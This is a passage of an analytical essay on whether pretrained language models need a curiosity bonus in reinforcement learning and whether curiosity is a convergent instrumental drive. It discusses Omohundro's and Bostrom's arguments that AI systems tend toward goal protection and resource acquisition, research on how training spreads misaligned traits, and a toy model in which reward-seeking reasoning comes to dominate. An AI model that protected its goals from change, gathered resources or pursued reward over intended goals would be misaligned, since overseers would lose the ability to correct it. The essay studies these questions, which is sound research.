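Of the four claims, the hardest to test is that the tasks that matter stay within coverage. Han and colleagues give some evidence against it from models available in 2024. They asked six models to write very simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the rules and some examples in the prompt. In Befunge, whose code runs in any direction across a grid, GPT-4o printed two-letter words perfectly after 10 examples but never calculated a factorial correctly. In the other language, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 copied a string correctly 95% of the time, while no other model exceeded 9%, but o1 sorted a list correctly only 1% of the time. The models seldom produced a correct program in either language, although they had seen these tasks in familiar ones.

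By autumn 2026, AI systems were solving problems that no human had solved. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved. So the model made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems and fully solved about 6%.

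Most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which they very roughly convert to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. OpenAI reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the tokens needed to find all ten of the results it published in August cost roughly $2,000, an average of about $200 per result.

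A model can make many attempts at a problem in response to a single prompt. A million tokens leave room for 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, and 20 million leave room for 2,000. The model could have tried one approach after another, or followed one idea for the whole three hours. OpenAI released the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can't tell how the model searched in the other cases.

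OpenAI searched on a far larger scale for its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a report that this took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports that the search lasted 88 hours and involved 2.7 million messages, an average of 270 per agent. The agents then spent 17 hours turning the result into a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The size of the search suggests that one agent working for three hours had little chance of finding the solution, although OpenAI may have used more agents than it needed.

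The best-known October result is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. It did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so the average of three hours may not apply to it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, which mathematicians had expected it to need. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues describe a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, and say the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 sets of results.

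These descriptions are compatible, since a new way to connect old ideas may itself be a clever idea. A proof can be very unlikely as a whole even when none of its steps is. Suppose a proof needs 30 connections between known ideas, and the model makes each one correctly half the time. It would write the whole proof in one pass about once in a billion attempts. If it could check each connection before moving on, it would need only about 60 tries in total. In practice, a solver can often check that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof, so real searches are much harder than this.

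The October results therefore show that a trained system can find solutions well beyond those in its pretraining text. They don't show that the base model could already produce the new solutions, because OpenAI has not published how often its base model solves any of these problems. We also don't know why the model made no reported progress on the other 91% or so. Some of those problems may need more compute, and others may need a concept that the model would almost never try.

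OpenAI has also revealed very little about training. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complains that outsiders know nothing about the model's architecture, training or post-training. Members of OpenAI's 2025 mathematical olympiad team were no more specific when Scientific American asked how they had trained their earlier model. They said that reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour and penalises bad behaviour, and that letting the model think for hours had brought surprising gains. That description fits training with or without a curiosity bonus. The 2026 mathematical results can't support the argument that bonuses are unnecessary until someone establishes that these models were trained without one.

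Marcus also points out that the system may owe its success to the ease of checking mathematics and may not work as well elsewhere. Some tasks depend on facts that reasoning can't supply, such as the layout of a new game or the preferences of a particular student. The right answer may be outside the model's coverage even when a good way to find it, such as asking the student, is well within it. In that case, the model can succeed without a curiosity bonus if the task reward depends on what it finds out.

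### Three senses of "unnecessary"

A capable pretrained model might not need a curiosity bonus to start learning, to reach the best possible result, or to learn from a small amount of reward data. The argument is much stronger for the first of these than for the other two.

A single successful run without a curiosity bonus proves that a model can start learning without one, and there are now many such runs. R1-Zero, for example, learned with standard clipping and no entropy bonus. Models still need problems they can sometimes solve, or easier problems that lead up to the harder ones.

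Successful runs without a bonus are much weaker evidence about the best achievable result, because a bonus might have improved them. The published experiments on small models report that bonuses add a few percentage points, but mostly over weak baselines. A fair test would train the same large base model with and without a bonus, using a strong recipe, equal compute, large benchmarks and several random seeds. Han and colleagues' objection also applies, since a model that starts learning easily may still end up with a worse way of reasoning than a model with a different prior.

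The claim that a bonus is unnecessary has the weakest support when reward data is scarce. In Foster and colleagues' theory, passive exploration may do worst in this setting. The effort of checking answers hardly matters in most RLVR, but even in mathematics some judgements take a lot of expert time. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, so more than half can't yet be fully checked by computer. Working out whether the proofs contain important new ideas will take mathematicians months.

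If each software check in RepExp's protein experiment had been a $500 laboratory test and the number of checks had stayed the same, finding one plausible sequence would have cost about $3,400 with the novelty bonus and $120,000 with random selection. When the bonus was used to select answers to check, it also helped strong models more reliably than weak ones, so it was more useful with a more capable pretrained model, which is the opposite of what the argument implies.

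## Whether this counts against curiosity as a convergent drive

The claim that capable agents converge on curiosity is about what agents do to achieve their goals, whereas the finding that a model can start learning without a curiosity bonus is about how people train models. Whether the finding counts against the claim depends on exactly what the claim predicts.

### What the convergence thesis predicts

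The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. This list doesn't include curiosity. The closest drive Omohundro named is creativity, one of four in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro explained that most goals require physical and computational resources, so rational systems with very different goals will develop some of the same subgoals.

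In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals because these help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom expected agents to value many kinds of information, but only as a means to their final goals. An agent has no general reason to seek knowledge that doesn't help with its goal, and one that can consult a reliable expert may need little knowledge of its own.

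*Instrumental convergence*, a reference article from the website Arbital, proposes as a rough threshold that a strategy is convergent if at least 90% of possible goals seem to call for it. The strategy has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket will get you to San Francisco, but it's a bad choice if a $400 ticket will too. Similarly, an agent may benefit from learning a fact but do better by spending its time on something else.

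One objection to the thesis is that if we picked an agent's desires at random, we would have no reason to think it more likely than not that the agent would choose to improve its own mind or gather resources. A common reply is that these steps help the agent in later choices, a benefit that a model of a single choice leaves out.

### Why free information never hurts

For information, the thesis has some mathematical support. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes by the agent's own standards, weighted by their probabilities:

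average over findings of (best expected utility after the finding) ≥ best expected utility without looking

Suppose an agent has two actions. The safe one is worth 0.6 for certain. The gamble is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected utility is 0.5, and an agent that knows nothing more will play safe. Now suppose a free test shows in advance how the gamble will turn out. The agent gambles if the result is good and plays safe if it is bad, for an average of (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. A less accurate test is worth less:

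| Accuracy of the test | Best choice after a good result | Expected utility | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Either action | 0.6 | 0 |
| 80% | Gamble | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 100% | Gamble | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the test is 60% accurate, a good result raises the gamble's expected utility only to 0.6, no better than playing safe. The agent has learned something, but that doesn't help it make a better decision. Its expected utility never falls below 0.6, because it can always ignore the test.

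The proof works for any goal, from making paperclips to curing patients, which makes information-seeking a good candidate for a convergent drive. However, the theorem allows the value of information to be zero, so it does not imply that every agent will seek it. The theorem also assumes that gathering information uses no resources and leaves the situation unchanged, which may be false if a rival is watching. It assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and does not prefer ignorance, as someone avoiding film spoilers does. Finally, it assumes that the agent can instantly work out everything that follows from what it knows, whereas a real agent needs time and computing power to reason.

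### Information-seeking without curiosity

An agent that runs the test to get the higher payoff is seeking information, but it need not be curious. Intrinsic curiosity means valuing novelty or knowledge for its own sake. Soares argued in 2023 that people often confuse the two when they think about AI. To learn about the world, an AI probably has to notice when something surprises it and investigate until it can explain it. Curiosity makes people do this, but a different mind could do it because it has worked out that explanations help it achieve its goals. Soares compares this to a robot without a survival instinct that avoids walking in front of a truck because being hit would stop it from fetching the coffee. He accepts that an AI might develop something like a human drive, but argues that the usefulness of curious behaviour doesn't show that it will.

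The Arbital article has a similar example. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets. Likewise, an agent that only wanted paperclips would calculate how many more it could make by learning a fact, and would look for the fact if it was worth the effort. The article contrasts this with humans, who have a separate curiosity drive.

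A commenter on Soares's post objected that an agent has to become intelligent before it can explore as part of a plan. A drive to explore could help it become intelligent, because it would learn from free play long before it could calculate the value of a fact. The Arbital article accepts that some kinds of development may produce separate drives, and suggests humans as an example, since our ancestors spent a long time learning from rewards before they could plan.

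Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, so a language model might acquire a drive in a similar way. But language models begin this training with some ability to reason. A drive that crudely compares the value of a fact with the effort of finding it is less useful to a model that can already make the comparison by reasoning. Qwen3-8B could do this in Ding and colleagues' box game when it had the probabilities.

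### From designers' bonuses to agents' drives

Researchers who trained game-playing agents repeatedly reinvented the curiosity bonus in different forms. Someone might infer that curiosity is useful to almost any agent, and that capable agents will therefore converge on it. By the same reasoning, language models' success without a bonus would be evidence against convergence.

This inference was weak even before language models came along. The thesis is about agents with different goals, but these designers all had roughly the same goal of getting high scores in games with rare rewards. They also read each other's papers and borrowed ideas from psychology, so their inventions were not independent.

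Simulations provide better evidence that curiosity is useful in many environments. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents with six different intrinsic rewards in a wide range of artificial environments. Novelty and information gain did especially well. Novelty rewards the agent for visiting places it has rarely been, and information gain rewards it for observations that change its model of the environment. With few exceptions, information gain was best for discovering every place and for building an accurate model, while novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. The other rankings depended heavily on the environment and the measure of success. Combining novelty and information gain always came close to the best result and also worked well for collecting external rewards.

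These results suggest that some form of curiosity is widely useful to agents without prior knowledge. Gruaz and colleagues assumed that their agents knew nothing in advance about the environment's structure. Pretraining gives a language model a great deal of such knowledge, so its success without a curiosity bonus does not conflict with their findings.

That success has at least three possible interpretations. It might count against the thesis that curiosity is a convergent drive, because capable systems worked without it. It might mean that people had already done the exploring and the model learned from their records. Or it might have no bearing on the thesis, because a reward used in training isn't a drive in the trained agent.

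### Success without a bonus as counterevidence

R1-Zero and Ring-Zero solved difficult mathematics problems although nobody rewarded them for novelty. If every capable agent needed curiosity, they should have failed.

The thesis that curiosity is a convergent drive predicts that agents will seek useful information, not that their designers will reward them for novelty. A competition mathematics problem normally contains all the facts needed to solve it, so the model has nothing to look up, though it may have to try several approaches by reasoning. When a task does contain hidden facts, the strongest recent models can look for them efficiently, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

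The results without a curiosity bonus refute the claim that capable learners always need a reward for novelty, but not the broader claim that capable agents seek useful information.

This defence could become too easy, because a supporter of the thesis could explain any failure to explore by saying that the information wasn't worth finding or that the agent wasn't capable enough. To test the thesis fairly, researchers would have to calculate the value of the information themselves and measure the agent's capability on other tasks. Schmied and colleagues' bandit problem meets the first condition, since trying new buttons clearly had value, and their Gemma 2 models still left many untried. Those models were small, though, and according to the Arbital article, convergence should become stronger as agents get better at achieving their goals. A model that planned expertly in other tasks but ignored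 valuable information that was easy to get would be a much more serious counterexample.

### Exploration that people had already done

Another explanation, close to Gwern's suggestion about human records, is that the people whose writing the model learned from had already done the exploring. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* calls web crawling a "Novelty Pump" because, after deduplication, almost every new page gave language models something they hadn't seen. On this view, the people who collected the text supplied the novelty that a bonus makes a game-playing agent find for itself.

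Some experiments support this explanation. Bansal et al. and Gandhi et al. both increased the gain from reinforcement learning by changing the text a model was trained on beforehand.

This explanation may fit any outcome, in which case it doesn't predict whether a model will need a curiosity bonus. If the model needs one, a proponent can conclude that curiosity is necessary, and if it doesn't, the proponent can say that someone else was curious on its behalf.

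Researchers could test whether people's earlier exploration makes the bonus unnecessary by removing every example of a particular technique from the pretraining text, then training one copy of the model with a bonus and one without. If the explanation is right, the copy without a bonus should have much more trouble finding the technique than it would have had with the full text, while its performance on other problems should hardly change. If it finds the technique just as easily, the explanation is wrong for that technique. Removing every indirect trace from trillions of tokens would be hard, so an artificial language like the one Abdulsalam and colleagues used would be a better place to start.

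AlphaZero shows that exploration doesn't always have to come from human records. It had no curiosity bonus either, but its search actively explored by trying moves it had examined less often.

Old records also can't contain facts about a new situation, such as a new student's preferences. A model can learn how to find things out from people's exploration, but it still has to discover some facts itself.

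### Rewards in training and drives in the agent

A curiosity bonus helps determine how an agent's weights change, but it doesn't follow that the agent wants novelty. If a bonus leads an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge to a new room with treasure in it, the agent may learn only that going to that room is rewarded. An agent could also come to want novelty without a curiosity bonus. According to the Arbital article, natural selection gave humans a curiosity drive, although it selected for reproduction.

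Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents often pursue unintended goals in situations unlike those they trained on. They studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, because training history alone doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do. If so, we can't tell whether an agent is curious just from whether it was trained with a curiosity bonus.

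A curiosity bonus gives weak evidence about the particular model that received it, and much less about capable agents in general. Rewards usually affect behaviour in the intended direction. Schmied and colleagues' smallest model, for example, tried more buttons after they rewarded it for trying new ones. A model that has earned rewards for novelty is probably more likely to value it than a model that hasn't.

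### An agent with a complete map

Suppose a courier robot has an accurate map of a city that never changes. The map shows everything that matters for deliveries but leaves out details such as the colours of the front doors. The robot can also work out the best route instantly, so nothing it could see on the way would change its route. If it cares only about deliveries, it will drive straight to each address, but if it is intrinsically curious, it may go out of its way to look at the doors.

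The thesis predicts that a robot of the first kind won't explore, so its direct routes aren't evidence against convergence. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and fixes itself there permanently. It then has little use for complex information, and it digests part of its own brain.

A language model solving a mathematics problem is only partly in the robot's position. It may have all the facts, but it can't instantly work out what follows from them, so it may still have to search.

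The map example also shows the limits of saying that exploration has moved. A surveyor may have walked every street to draw the map, or a computer program may have designed the city and printed the map at the same time, in which case nobody explored. The robot would drive the same routes either way. Who explored is part of the map's history and doesn't tell us whether the robot is curious.

### An agent that must pay for information

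Now suppose the agent with the safe action and the gamble has to pay for the perfect test. The test is worth 0.2, so an agent that seeks information only for the payoff should buy it at any price below 0.2. A second agent that is intrinsically curious and values learning the result at an extra 0.1 should buy it at any price below 0.3.

| Price of the test | Expected payoff after buying | Payoff without buying | Information-seeking agent | Intrinsically curious agent |
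|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Buys | Buys |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Doesn't buy | Buys |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |

The two agents behave differently only when the price is between 0.2 and 0.3. An observer might call both curious after seeing them only at a price of 0.10, or neither curious after seeing them only at 0.35.

Some animals do give up too much for information in this sense. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which monkeys sacrificed rewards for information that earned them nothing, and rats left a cage with free food to explore a maze. Gruaz and colleagues mention people who risked an electric shock to find out how a magic trick worked.

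Moreno-Bote and colleagues conclude from behaviour like this that an animal's highest objective is to keep its future actions and experiences varied, and that food and water are means to that end. This reverses the convergence thesis, in which exploration is the means. Even if they are right about animals, it doesn't follow that agents in general will be the same. Monkeys, rats and people share ancestors and all had to learn about the world within a single lifetime, whereas a language model can start with a copy of another model's weights.

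Giving up too much for a test doesn't prove intrinsic curiosity, either. The agent may have misjudged the test's value, or it may have learned to run a test first in every situation. Researchers could check for a habit by offering useless information that is new in some trials and familiar in others. An agent with a habit would give something up for both about equally often, while a curious agent would do so more often for the new information.

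### Two identical policies

If engineers trained two copies of a model, one with a curiosity bonus and one without, and by extraordinary coincidence both ended up with exactly the same weights, the two models would give every answer the same probability in every situation. If curiosity is a property of the trained model, then either both are curious or neither is, even though only one was trained with the bonus.

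The two would differ again if training continued, because only one would keep receiving rewards for novelty. A game-playing agent that is still learning arguably includes the process that updates it. In that case, the bonus helps direct the agent's behavior, and calling it a drive makes some sense. But most language models have fixed weights when people use them, so a bonus from training no longer acts on them, although its effects may remain.

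Nobody can compare two models in every possible situation, and two that behave identically in a thousand tests may behave differently in the next one. Knowing that only one was trained with a curiosity bonus could help us guess where they might differ.

### When a missing bonus should change our minds

Success without a bonus is evidence against convergence to the extent that it would be more likely if the thesis were false than if it were true. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration. Each row starts from a 50% belief in the claim, so the new belief is the first probability divided by the sum of the two.

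| Claim | Chance of success without a bonus if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable learners always need a reward for novelty | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Agents with different goals seek useful information | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Capable agents come to value novelty for its own sake | 80% | 70% | 53% |

The first claim becomes much less likely, as it should. It has a 10% chance in the table because a reported success might have involved a hidden reward for novelty. The probability of the second claim doesn't change, because an agent can seek information whether or not its designers rewarded novelty.

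The third might even become slightly more believable, because designers wouldn't need to add a bonus if capable agents tended to become curious by themselves. But someone who thinks curiosity seldom develops without a reward for it could reasonably swap the two probabilities, which would lower belief to 47%. Since it's so unclear whether the evidence should raise or lower belief, it shouldn't count for much.

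The missing bonus is more informative about a single model. Suppose that 30% of models trained with a bonus become intrinsically curious, and 10% of those trained without one. If we consider both kinds of training equally likely for a given model, the chance that it is curious is 20%. Learning that it had no bonus lowers the chance to 10%.

Direct tests would soon matter more than this training history. Suppose the model refuses to give up reward for useless information, which a curious model would do only 5% of the time and any other model 95% of the time. The chance that it is curious falls to about 1.3% if we don't know how it was trained, and to about 0.6% if we know it had no bonus. The more we know about how a model behaves, the less we learn from whether it was trained with a bonus, and for the two models with identical weights we learn nothing from it.

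Strong evidence against convergence on information-seeking would have to come from agents that could benefit from looking. Suppose we gave the convergence thesis a 50% chance of being true, then saw a highly capable agent repeatedly ignore valuable information that was easy to get. If we expected that behavior 5% of the time under the thesis and 50% of the time otherwise, our belief in the thesis would fall to about 9%. R1-Zero's success at mathematics is not this kind of evidence, because the training gave the model no opportunity to look anything up.

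### Watching information-seeking grow

A more direct test would be to train models without a curiosity bonus on tasks with hidden facts and see whether they look for information more often as training continues. Researchers would need a way to measure how training changes a trait that isn't explicitly part of the reward.

Two recent methods address this problem. The first is Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research introduced it in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework is mainly meant to explain why misaligned traits spread, but the same question applies to information-seeking.

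Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, developed a closely related method. They showed that the change in a trait during one training step obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

change in the trait = covariance of (growth factor, trait score) + average change in the scores

The growth factor is an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before it. The second term is zero for a trait that researchers can read directly from the answer, since the same text always gets the same score.

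Suppose a rollout scores 1 if the model looks something up before answering and 0 if it doesn't, and 10% of rollouts score 1. If an update makes those rollouts 20% more likely, their growth factor is 1.2. The other rollouts' average growth factor must then fall to about 0.98, because the probabilities still sum to 1. The covariance between score and growth factor is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, so the trait rises from 10% to 12% of rollouts. If no rollout ever has the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't become more common, however useful it might be.

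Soubki and colleagues also found that training can spread a trait that has no effect on the reward, which they call hitchhiking. They gave some actions such a trait in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. GRPO made the trait more common when it tended to accompany high-quality actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany low-quality ones.

They then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a suggested answer that was right in some fraction of cases, and they rewarded the model only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model learned to rely on them and followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests.

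Information-seeking could grow in the same way. If looking things up helps in most training tasks, a model may learn to do it even when it already knows the answer. A rise in lookups alone would therefore not show information-seeking, let alone an intrinsic drive. Researchers would have to score useful and useless lookups separately. If useful lookups rose while useless ones fell, the model would be responding to the value of information. If both rose, the model might have learned a habit or become curious. Tests that vary how much the model must give up to look something up, and whether the information is novel or familiar, could help distinguish the two.

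Measurements like these could also help decide between the three interpretations of the language-model results:

| Experiment, with no bonus unless stated | Result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Train copies of a model to pursue very different goals in the same world of hidden facts | Useful looking grows for nearly every goal | Convergence on information-seeking |
| The same | Capable copies keep ignoring valuable information | Evidence against convergence |
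| Repeat with a model whose pretraining text contained few examples of investigation | Useful looking no longer grows | People's earlier exploration was necessary |
| Train copies with and without a bonus, fix their weights and charge them for useless information | Both pay equally often | The bonus did not create a lasting drive |

The copies need different goals because a convergent drive is one that arises across different goals. Language models trained on mathematics, programming and games mostly receive rewards for succeeding at the task they were given. One copy could instead try to reach a game's exit, another to avoid it for as long as possible, and another to collect every blue object.

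In the third experiment, if the model never looks for information at the start, training has no such behavior to strengthen, so the model will not learn to look even if doing so would be valuable. Researchers would need to check before training that the model looks for information at least occasionally.

The variety of training tasks may matter too. *Physics of RL* describes a toy mathematical model of reward-seeking, in which an AI reasons about how to get a high reward. In the model, this reasoning can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training tasks are diverse enough. The same could be true of information-seeking. A routine such as opening a particular file helps with one kind of task, whereas asking which missing fact would change the decision helps with many. If the analogy holds, more diverse training without a bonus should increase useful information-seeking,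 even on unfamiliar tasks. However, the toy model concerns a different trait, and real training may not follow the same pattern.

Higher scores are also no substitute for measuring curiosity. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) studied language models that learned to answer questions with a search engine. Reinforcement learning had raised their accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. To find the source of the gain, Selvendran divided four roles, such as deciding whether to search and writing the search queries, between each trained agent and its earlier version. Better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Picking out the final answer accounted for more of it in larger models and in those that already formatted their answers correctly. A search agent can therefore improve a great deal without getting much better at asking questions.

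Trait Selection Decomposition could help measure whether training favours information-seeking, if researchers define the trait carefully enough to exclude useless searching. It couldn't by itself show that a model values knowledge for its own sake. To show that, researchers would have to offer the trained model facts it can't use and see what it gives up to learn them.
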